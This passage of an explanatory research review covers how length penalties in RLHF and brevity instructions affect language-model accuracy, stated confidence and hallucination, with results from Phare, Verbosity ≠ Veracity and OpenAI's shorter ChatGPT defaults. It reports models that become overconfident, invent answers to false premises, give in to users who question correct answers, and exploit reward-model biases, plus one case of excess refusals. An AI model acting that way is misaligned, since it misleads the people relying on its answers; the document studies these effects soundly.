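The reward model scores the two longer answers higher, so training would make them more probable, but the penalty makes training favour the two shorter ones instead. Anything else the shorter answers have in common, such as a lack of hedges like "I am not sure", also becomes more probable.

### More mistakes, slightly more confidence

The researchers measured length on 50 new prompts, with four answers to each. They tested knowledge with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 TriviaQA questions without answer options. For each TriviaQA question, the model also had to give the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against reference answers.

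| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a length penalty and by 43 points with the strongest one. Accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4, so the model became more overconfident mainly because it made more mistakes.

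Its stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, as the lower AUC shows. Scaling down every probability the model gives could reduce the calibration error, but would not improve the AUC, which depends only on how the probabilities rank the answers.

The main evidence that the penalty caused these changes comes from the runs without it. They used the same original model, reward model, prompts and number of steps, but accuracy, confidence and AUC barely changed. If RLHF in general had caused the overconfidence, it should have appeared in these runs too. The results with λ = 4 mostly lie in between, as expected if the penalty were responsible, but the changes in confidence and accuracy there could be due to chance.

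With λ = 8, the changes in accuracy, confidence, AUC and calibration error were all statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, compared with 53% to 58% without a penalty. Such a wide interval suggests the four runs differed a lot, so one or two of them may account for much of the average drop.

It is less clear why accuracy fell. The model probably didn't lose much knowledge, since its MMLU score held up. But an MMLU answer is a single letter, which leaves little to shorten, whereas on TriviaQA the model has to recall the answer itself. The penalized model may have been more likely to give the first answer it came up with.

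The model may also have refused to answer more often. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure this but consider it unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with reference answers. However, a refusal would fail that comparison and count as a mistake. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. With λ = 8, the calibration error is 0.41 and the gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0.43, but the error could not be smaller than the gap if all the measures covered the same answers. One possible reason is that some replies contained no usable probability and counted only towards accuracy. Such replies would probably explain only a few points of the drop in accuracy.

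### Why shorter answers might sound surer

The proposed mechanism has two parts: hedges take up words, and reward models already prefer answers without them.

Fein and colleagues tested the second part by comparing plain answers ("The answer is ...") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ..."). The hedge adds about nine tokens, so a penalty with λ = 8 would lower the reward by about 0.7 points. But even without a length penalty, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the researchers hedged the correct answer, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6% on average. A hedge should make a wrong answer better because it warns the reader, though a reward model may reasonably score a correct answer higher without one.

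Reward models also favour answers that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a confidence score to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two answers differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

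This preference may come partly from people. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the texts that raters had chosen and rejected. They found that raters were biased against hedges but did not favour expressions of certainty. A reward model's scores followed a similar pattern, averaging 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements that stressed certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. The plain statement is usually the shortest of the three, so a length penalty and the reward model's scores both favour it.

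Lamparth and colleagues cite Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025), who found that models can write more when they are unsure, and that these longer answers tend to be worse. A per-token penalty would then be largest for the answers that most need a warning, so those answers may lose the most text.

This makes the mechanism plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The researchers did not count hedges in the trained model's answers or check whether its reward had come to depend more on confidence. They measured confidence as the probability the model stated, and 90% takes no more words than 60%. For the mechanism to explain the result, the model must have learned to drop hedges from ordinary answers, and this habit must have carried over to the probabilities it gave for trivia questions.

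Leng and colleagues also found that ordinary RLHF, without a length penalty, made stated confidence less well calibrated, which seems to conflict with the runs at λ = 0. One likely reason is that their models had learned only from example answers, while Meta had already put Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct through preference training. That model was overconfident from the start, with 81% average confidence and 56% accuracy, so 600 more steps of RLHF may have had little left to change. The runs at λ = 0 show that the penalty made a difference in this experiment, but they don't show that RLHF without a penalty generally leaves calibration unharmed.

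### Other possible side effects

A length penalty may not always lead to overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of penalty with other models and a different reward model, and that the trained models became too cautious and refused too often. The researchers gave only examples of the refusals and did not compare how often models refused with and without the penalty. Still, the side effect may depend on which other features the reward model overrates.

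Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) identified some of these features for the Skywork reward model. They rewrote answers without changing their length, then compared the reward model's scores with the preferences of a strong AI judge. Of 17 features they examined, 10 raised the reward model's scores even though the judge preferred answers without them. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The audit did not cover stated confidence. A policy may never learn to exploit all of these features, but any of them could become more common when extra length no longer raises the reward.

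A length penalty could also encourage flattery, since contradicting someone tactfully presumably takes more words than agreeing. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for the model and the post. But there was no clear sign in the training runs that the penalty increased flattery. When a user questioned a correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one 58% of the time without a penalty and 60% of the time with the strongest penalty.

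### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Correcting one bias can lead training to exploit another, a general problem that Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution". They classify corrections by whether the answers' true quality improves and whether another feature unrelated to quality also changes.

| True quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
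|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

When a fix introduces a new bias, the developer can easily miss it because the answers do get better. The bias may cause trouble only later, for example when the developer trains the next model.

The class can also depend on the answers that developers use to estimate the original bias. In one simulation, the researchers changed only the average length of these answers, by 1.5 standard deviations, and the class changed from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

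They classify the training runs with λ = 8 as harmful substitution because confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell. This treats TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality. If they used MMLU accuracy, which did not change, the same runs would count as neutral substitution. The label also doesn't imply that the extra confidence caused the mistakes. If the penalty lowered accuracy by making the model answer too hastily, and separately made it a little more confident, the runs would still count as harmful substitution, but fixing the model's confidence would leave most of the damage in place.

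### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking how often it picks the better one or how strongly its scores correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish success from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if it uses every answer's true quality.

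The proof uses a simple linear example, which works with slightly different numbers for length and confidence. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, its stated confidence and its true quality:

original reward = length + confidence + quality

The correction removes length:

corrected reward = confidence + quality

All three features are normally distributed among the starting model's answers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The covariance rule for RLHF is then exact, so training moves the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by the KL weight β, which is 1 here.

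Suppose longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, and confidence is unrelated to quality. The covariance of confidence with the original reward is −0.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.5, so ordinary training raises average confidence to 0.5. Its covariance with the corrected reward is 1, so training on that reward raises average confidence to 1. Rewarding length favoured less confident answers, so removing that reward raises confidence further, even though the correction adds no reward for confidence.

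The table gives the results for four starting models that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence after training: original, corrected | Quality after training: original, corrected | Outcome of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | Success |
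| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5, 1 | 1.25, 1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1 | Overcorrection |

With models C and D, the correction makes the trained model's answers worse, but a developer who tests it on a fixed set of answers could miss this. Suppose the three features are uncorrelated in that set. The correction then lowers the correlation between reward and length from 0.58 to 0 and raises the correlation between reward and true quality from 0.58 to 0.71, a clear improvement on both measures. These figures are the same whichever starting model the developer later trains, because the test involves only the reward and the fixed answers.

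The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Scores on fixed answers still have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Xueru Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models of varying quality, in which accuracy on a standard test had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning turned out. The proof also relies on fixed answers that differ from those the starting model would write. A developer who samples answers from the starting model and knows β can estimate the result of training in advance by giving more weight to the answers that training would make more probable. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model mostly writes answers that the starting model rarely produces.

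A second theorem shows that developers can identify the class by measuring the answers of two models, one trained with the correction and one without. This is nearly true by definition, since the classes depend only on how quality and the other features differ between these models. Still, it leads Lamparth and colleagues to recommend testing the corrected reward on at least two different starting models, either in a short training run or by using it to pick the best of several answers. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as quality. Even then, developers can rule out substitution only for the features they measured, and true quality may be hard to measure.

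### Thirty published corrections

None of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey reported enough to establish a clean success. Quality fell in at least one setting in five of them, although the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own re-test of calibration and of the method that removes a length direction. Twelve others reported better answers from the trained model but did not check enough other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the trained model's quality.

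One of the five is the length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO. In one comparison with the same KL weight, it lowered the win rate of the model's summaries from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues did not consider the drop statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the judge, GPT-4, may have favoured the longer summaries because of their length.

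Some of the twelve did look at a feature other than quality. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), for example, tracked refusals as well as length, and found that their method raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. But a higher win rate with shorter answers doesn't rule out a rise in confidence. Missing measurements don't mean a correction failed, though, and most of these researchers could not have known which measurements the new framework would require.

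### Correcting confidence as well

Developers could also correct the preference for confidence directly. Leng and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In one, they trained the reward model further, so that it scored high stated confidence above low on answers raters had chosen, and the reverse on answers they had rejected. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this cut the calibration error of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by 6.44 percentage points on school mathematics and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

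The other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here the answer is scored without its confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the recent average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward, while a confidence of 0.3 subtracts 0.4. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above average.

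Both methods improved calibration and AUC over ordinary RLHF while keeping accuracy about the same or better. But "better than usual" still means scored higher by the reward model, so a convincing wrong answer could earn a bonus for sounding sure. Leng and colleagues did not combine either method with a length penalty. If most of the damage in the TriviaQA results came from extra mistakes, correcting confidence might warn readers about those mistakes without preventing them.

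### From stated confidence to readers

The training runs used one small model, one reward model, one set of prompts and one AI grader. The strongest penalty shortened answers by 34 tokens compared with no penalty, and by only 22 compared with the original model. A larger cut might do more harm, but a larger model might be better at leaving out padding while keeping its warnings. The experiment shows that a length penalty can have this side effect, but not how often it does in practice.

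It also did not involve readers. People usually see an assistant's wording, not a probability, and a model that gives higher probabilities on request may hedge just as often in ordinary answers. Even if it hedges less, readers' confidence could rise or fall. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, more certain wording raised readers' confidence and shorter explanations lowered it, though less reliably. The effect of length could still outweigh the effect of wording if a penalty shortened answers a lot and changed their wording only slightly.

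A follow-up with people could settle this by showing them four kinds of answers to the same questions:

- answers from the model trained without a penalty
- the same answers with the hedges removed
- answers from the model trained with a penalty
- the same answers with hedges added wherever the first model had used them

The questions should be hard for most readers to check, and the models should answer in their ordinary style, without being asked for a probability. Each reader would see only one version of each answer and estimate how likely it is to be correct. Because the training runs seem to have differed so much, the answers should come from every run.

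The researchers would then compare readers' confidence with each model's accuracy, and measure how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Questions that both models get wrong would be especially informative, because higher confidence there can't be due to better answers. If readers trust the penalized model's mistakes more, and adding hedges removes the difference, the missing hedges are misleading them. If readers trust those mistakes less, brevity is helping despite the missing hedges. A separate group of raters could choose between the hedged and unhedged versions, to test whether their choices would train the next reward model to prefer unhedged answers.

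## Short answers in deployed assistants

Companies can get shorter answers without retraining a model by adding an instruction to be brief to its standing instructions. Dora (2025) points out in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that many do this because short answers cost less and arrive sooner. Dora's employer, Giskard, which tests AI models, used its Phare benchmark to measure how such an instruction affects a model's answers.

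### A request for brevity and questions with false premises

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions generated from satirical articles and misleading forum posts in English, French and Spanish. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. No country has such a plan, but the paper's example of a bad answer names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the two governments.

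For about half of the questions, the instructions included a request for a short answer, such as "in a few words". The other instructions didn't specify a length. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the model had passed. If the question assumed an invented fact, the model had to avoid treating it as true, and it was enough to say that it knew of no such event. If the question was sensible and only the satirical answer was absurd, any other answer passed, even a wrong one. The score therefore measures whether a model avoids repeating a particular falsehood, not its general accuracy.

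Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when the instructions asked for brevity.

| Developer | Clearly worse when asked to be brief | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B |
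| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| DeepSeek | V3 (updated version) | V3 (original version) |
| xAI | Grok 2 | |
| Alibaba | | Qwen 2.5 Max |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%. Gemini failed more than twice as often when it had to be brief. The models in the last column may also have done slightly worse, since the margin of error for a difference between two groups of about 440 questions is roughly 6 points, enough to hide a small drop.

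Each model seems to have answered each question once, 446 of them with a request for brevity and 430 without. The two groups therefore contained different questions, and if the first group was harder, every model would look worse when asked to be brief. A difference in difficulty probably isn't the main explanation, because six models showed no clear drop.

Dora's explanation is that a good rebuttal takes more words than a made-up answer, so a model under pressure to be brief has to choose between inventing something and seeming unhelpful. Giskard did not test this, and it can't be quite right, because "I know of no such plan" is only six words long and the judges would have accepted it.

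Another possible reason is that an instruction to answer in a few words suggests that an answer exists. Or a model may notice a false premise only while writing about the subject, in which case a short answer ends too soon. If so, a model that first reasons at length in private should be able to answer briefly without losing accuracy. Le Jeune and colleagues tested only models that don't reason this way. They also reported the effect of brevity only for the satirical questions, so their results don't show that it does more harm there than on ordinary factual questions.

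Phare's second edition included models that reason before they answer, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that these models were better than others at rejecting a false claim that a user stated outright, but no better when the user built the claim into a question. Berenstein does not report how requests for brevity affected these models. Models released since then may handle such requests better.

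### Padding when a model is unsure

Phare suggests that short answers can be less accurate, but Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) found in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* that longer answers were more often wrong. They asked 14 models to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could. They kept only questions whose correct answer was at most three words long, and counted any longer answer as verbose. They call answering verbosely despite the instruction "verbosity compensation" and compare it to how people hesitate when unsure.

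The longer answers took five forms. Some were vague, such as "It is very large" in reply to a question about the exact size of a dataset. Others repeated the question, listed several possible answers, or added details or formatting nobody had asked for. Llama 3 70B was the least likely to write too much, doing so in 14% of its answers. GPT-4o wrote too much in 29% of its answers on average, ranging from 15% for general knowledge to 50% for questions about books and films. The paper's abstract gives only the 50% figure.

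The researchers scored each answer by recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Questions about | Recall of answers up to three words | Recall of longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| A research paper | 63% | 42% |
| Several long documents | 51% | 42% |
| A book or film script | 39% | 30% |
| 30 documents, with the answer in the middle | 55% | 45% |
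| General knowledge | 66% | 53% |

The longer answers had lower recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Recall tends to favour long answers, because more words give more chances of a match, so a fairer measure might have shown a larger gap.

However, part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Every correct answer was short, but wrong answers could be any length, so even a model that never padded its answers would be wrong more often when its answer was long. Including questions with long correct answers might have weakened or reversed the pattern.

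Evidence that models pad when they are unsure also comes from measures other than accuracy. For three open models, Zhang and colleagues measured how low a probability each model gave to its own words. For a closed model, they sampled several answers to the same question and measured how much the answers differed. By both measures, uncertainty rose with the length of the answer. They also looked at the probabilities a model gave to possible first words. When the model was unsure, no informative word stood out, and it tended to begin with a safer word, such as one from the question, and then needed more words to finish the sentence.

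They also tried a version with longer texts, in which models were supposed to reason in steps of fewer than ten tokens. On general knowledge, GPT-3.5's recall was 81% when it kept every step that short and 56% when it did not. But the test used only 100 questions per dataset, and an answer with many short steps still counted as concise.

### Length as a cue to correctness

The two studies' results are compatible because length varied for different reasons. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, every model had the same instruction to be brief, and answers were longer where the model's uncertainty was higher. In Phare, the instruction changed. A long answer can therefore be a sign of uncertainty even though forcing the model to be brief makes its answers worse.

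An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why. Asked what costumes some teenagers have to wear, a model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit". The list included the correct answer, bunny costumes, although it would score zero on recall. The list also shows that the model was guessing. If a developer had forced it to name a single animal, it might have said "pig", and the reader couldn't have told that it was guessing.

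For readers who trust length, such padding is worse than useless. GPT-4o's answers about research papers make it possible to estimate by how much. About 32% of them were longer than three words. Recall was 70% for the short answers and 44% for the longer ones. If we treat these percentages as shares of correct answers, 23% of the correct answers were long, compared with 47% of the wrong ones. A reader who always had more confidence in a long answer than in a short one would then have an AUC of

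0.5 + (0.23 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.38

which is worse than guessing. A reader who did the opposite would have an AUC of 0.62. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, length told readers nothing about whether an answer was right. Here it would actively mislead them.

The calculation compares answers of a few words with slightly longer ones, from models instructed to be brief, so it doesn't justify distrusting every long answer. Length is a much weaker sign of a model's confidence when the model explains everything at length by default. A long answer may also be long because the model checked its work.

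Developers could also use a long answer as a cue to try again. Zhang and colleagues kept a small model's answer if it was short and otherwise passed the question to a larger model, whereas a length limit would have cut the long answer off. With a small Mistral model and GPT-4o, their method reduced the share of longer answers about research papers from 64% to 17%.

Whether brevity protects readers also depends on how much less they believe short answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on 16% of Phare's questions with neutral instructions and 36% when asked to be brief. Readers would therefore have to believe short false answers at most 44% as often as long ones (16/36) to end up with no more false beliefs than before. That seems unlikely, because in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers almost as often without an explanation as with arguments in their favour. The questions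 there were about science and mathematics, but the difference would have to be many times larger on satire to offset the extra failures.

### OpenAI's shorter defaults

OpenAI made ChatGPT's answers shorter several times in 2026. In May it made GPT-5.5 Instant, which people use for everyday questions, the default model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) describes the new answers as tighter "without losing substance", with less formatting, fewer needless follow-up questions and fewer emojis. According to Tom's Guide's *I tested GPT-5.5 Instant*, OpenAI says the model uses about 30% fewer words in some situations.

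OpenAI also reported that the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer in difficult conversations that users had flagged for errors. So a default model can become both briefer and more reliable, at least if the developer also improves other things.

But these figures seem to be drops in the number of false claims, and a shorter answer makes fewer claims of any kind. If the answers in these tests contained 30% fewer claims, they would have contained 30% fewer false ones even if the model were no more accurate. The drop of 52.5% would then mean that the share of claims that were false fell by about a third, and the drop of 37.3% would mean that it fell by only about a tenth. OpenAI doesn't say how much shorter the answers in these tests were.

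One of OpenAI's examples shows how writing more can help a model reach the right answer. A user uploads a solution to the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks whether it looks okay. The solution is wrong, but both the old model and the new one first call it correct. Both then substitute x = 3 into the equation and show that it doesn't work. The old model wrongly states that the equation has no solution, while the new one identifies the user's algebra mistake and gets the right answer, (3 + √33) / 2. If the new model had stopped after its first line, its answer would have been much shorter but wrong, and a reader who stopped there would have been misled.

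A later update to the same model again aimed at "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses", according to release notes quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. In August OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol, a model for paying users. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promises more focused answers and more reliable facts. It also introduces a slider that controls how much the model thinks before it answers, not how long the answer is. If brevity reduces accuracy partly by leaving less room to reason, it makes sense to control thinking and answer length separately.

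9to5Mac reports that the August update should adapt the amount of detail to each question and leave out detail that doesn't help. Bu and colleagues have a similar aim, and their reward model adjusts how much length counts based on the prompt. Adapting length to the question avoids the problem of a uniform limit, but the model has to recognize when a question needs a longer answer. The questions in Phare appear to need only a name or a number, so a model might misjudge them and answer too briefly.

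In October, with GPT-6, OpenAI began to replace some of the text in ChatGPT's answers with graphics, charts, forms and buttons. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, reports that the model adds these when they seem likely to help. When asked how to assemble a seven-speed bicycle, ChatGPT showed the main parts, with a button for more about each. A recipe for roast lamb recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests. Simple questions still get plain text, but users can ask for the interactive version. An OpenAI product manager said the aim was to make complex topics easier to learn.

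Answers with diagrams or charts could contain fewer words without looking less thorough. A detailed diagram might impress a reader who can't check it, as a long explanation can, although nobody has yet tested this for GPT-6. A bias towards such visuals would also be harder to correct for than a bias towards length, because style control of the kind Chatbot Arena introduced measures the length and formatting of text, not how convincing a chart looks.

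### Complaints about wordiness

OpenAI's changes conflict with the claimed loop, in which answers would keep getting longer. One reason for the changes may be that people dislike reading such long answers. The Tom's Guide reviewer welcomed GPT-5.5 Instant because it dropped the "yapping" that ChatGPT was known for and no longer answered a request for quick feedback with a small essay. This is one person's opinion, but OpenAI evidently sees a problem too, since it now writes that wordiness and too much formatting can make answers too long.

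It doesn't say whether complaints led to the changes. Cost could be another reason, since the company pays for every token its free users read. Complaints can have an effect, as in April 2025, when users complained that a new version of GPT-4o was too flattering and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Pressure for shorter answers limits only part of the loop. Someone can find an answer tedious and still believe it, perhaps because it is long. If so, complaints about length would stop answers from growing without reducing readers' misplaced confidence in long ones. A developer also couldn't use those complaints to find long, wrong answers that people were happy with.

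### When users adjust the answer

Some products let people choose how long answers are. Google's Gemini, for example, had options to make an answer shorter or longer. *Shorter and Simpler* (2025) reports an experiment in which 194 people used Gemini to ask about four health topics. *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, by Lee, Hua and Alayoubi, describes the method in more detail. The topics were controversial, so that participants might suspect misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One used Gemini without adjusting its answers, another could try the options, and the third was told to use them.

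People who adjusted the answers felt more in control. Those who felt more in control were more satisfied, found Gemini more credible and were more inclined to check its facts. Credibility had no clear effect on the intention to check, although the researchers had expected people who found Gemini more credible to check less.

This suggests that shorter answers need not lower trust, even though short explanations did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. People who ask for a short answer may not take its brevity as a sign that the model has little to say. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, since participants could also make answers longer, and choosing the length may have mattered more than the length itself.

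The effect of feeling in control on the other measures is also less certain than the effect of adjusting answers on feeling in control. The researchers randomly assigned the options, not the feeling of control, so people who like to take charge may just have rated everything higher. They also asked what people intended to do, and many who say they will check a fact don't. They asked how credible Gemini was, not how likely each answer was to be correct, so the results don't show whether the added trust was misplaced.

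### Missing data on readers

None of OpenAI's announcements includes data on how confident readers were in its answers, or how many errors they noticed, before and after the answers became shorter. The company measured the model's errors, but one would also need this data about readers.

If the new models make fewer mistakes and their shorter explanations make readers a little less confident, the gap between readers' confidence and the models' accuracy should narrow. But shortening answers can also make a model sound more certain, as the length penalty did in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. OpenAI's models may not have this problem, because they are far more capable than the small model in that experiment and the company has not said how it shortened their answers.

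Accuracy could also rise while readers get worse at spotting the remaining errors. Suppose a model's share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 6%, but readers believe 80% of the wrong answers instead of 60%. They would still believe fewer wrong answers, 4.8 per 100 answers instead of 6. If they believed nearly all of the wrong answers, the benefit would almost disappear.
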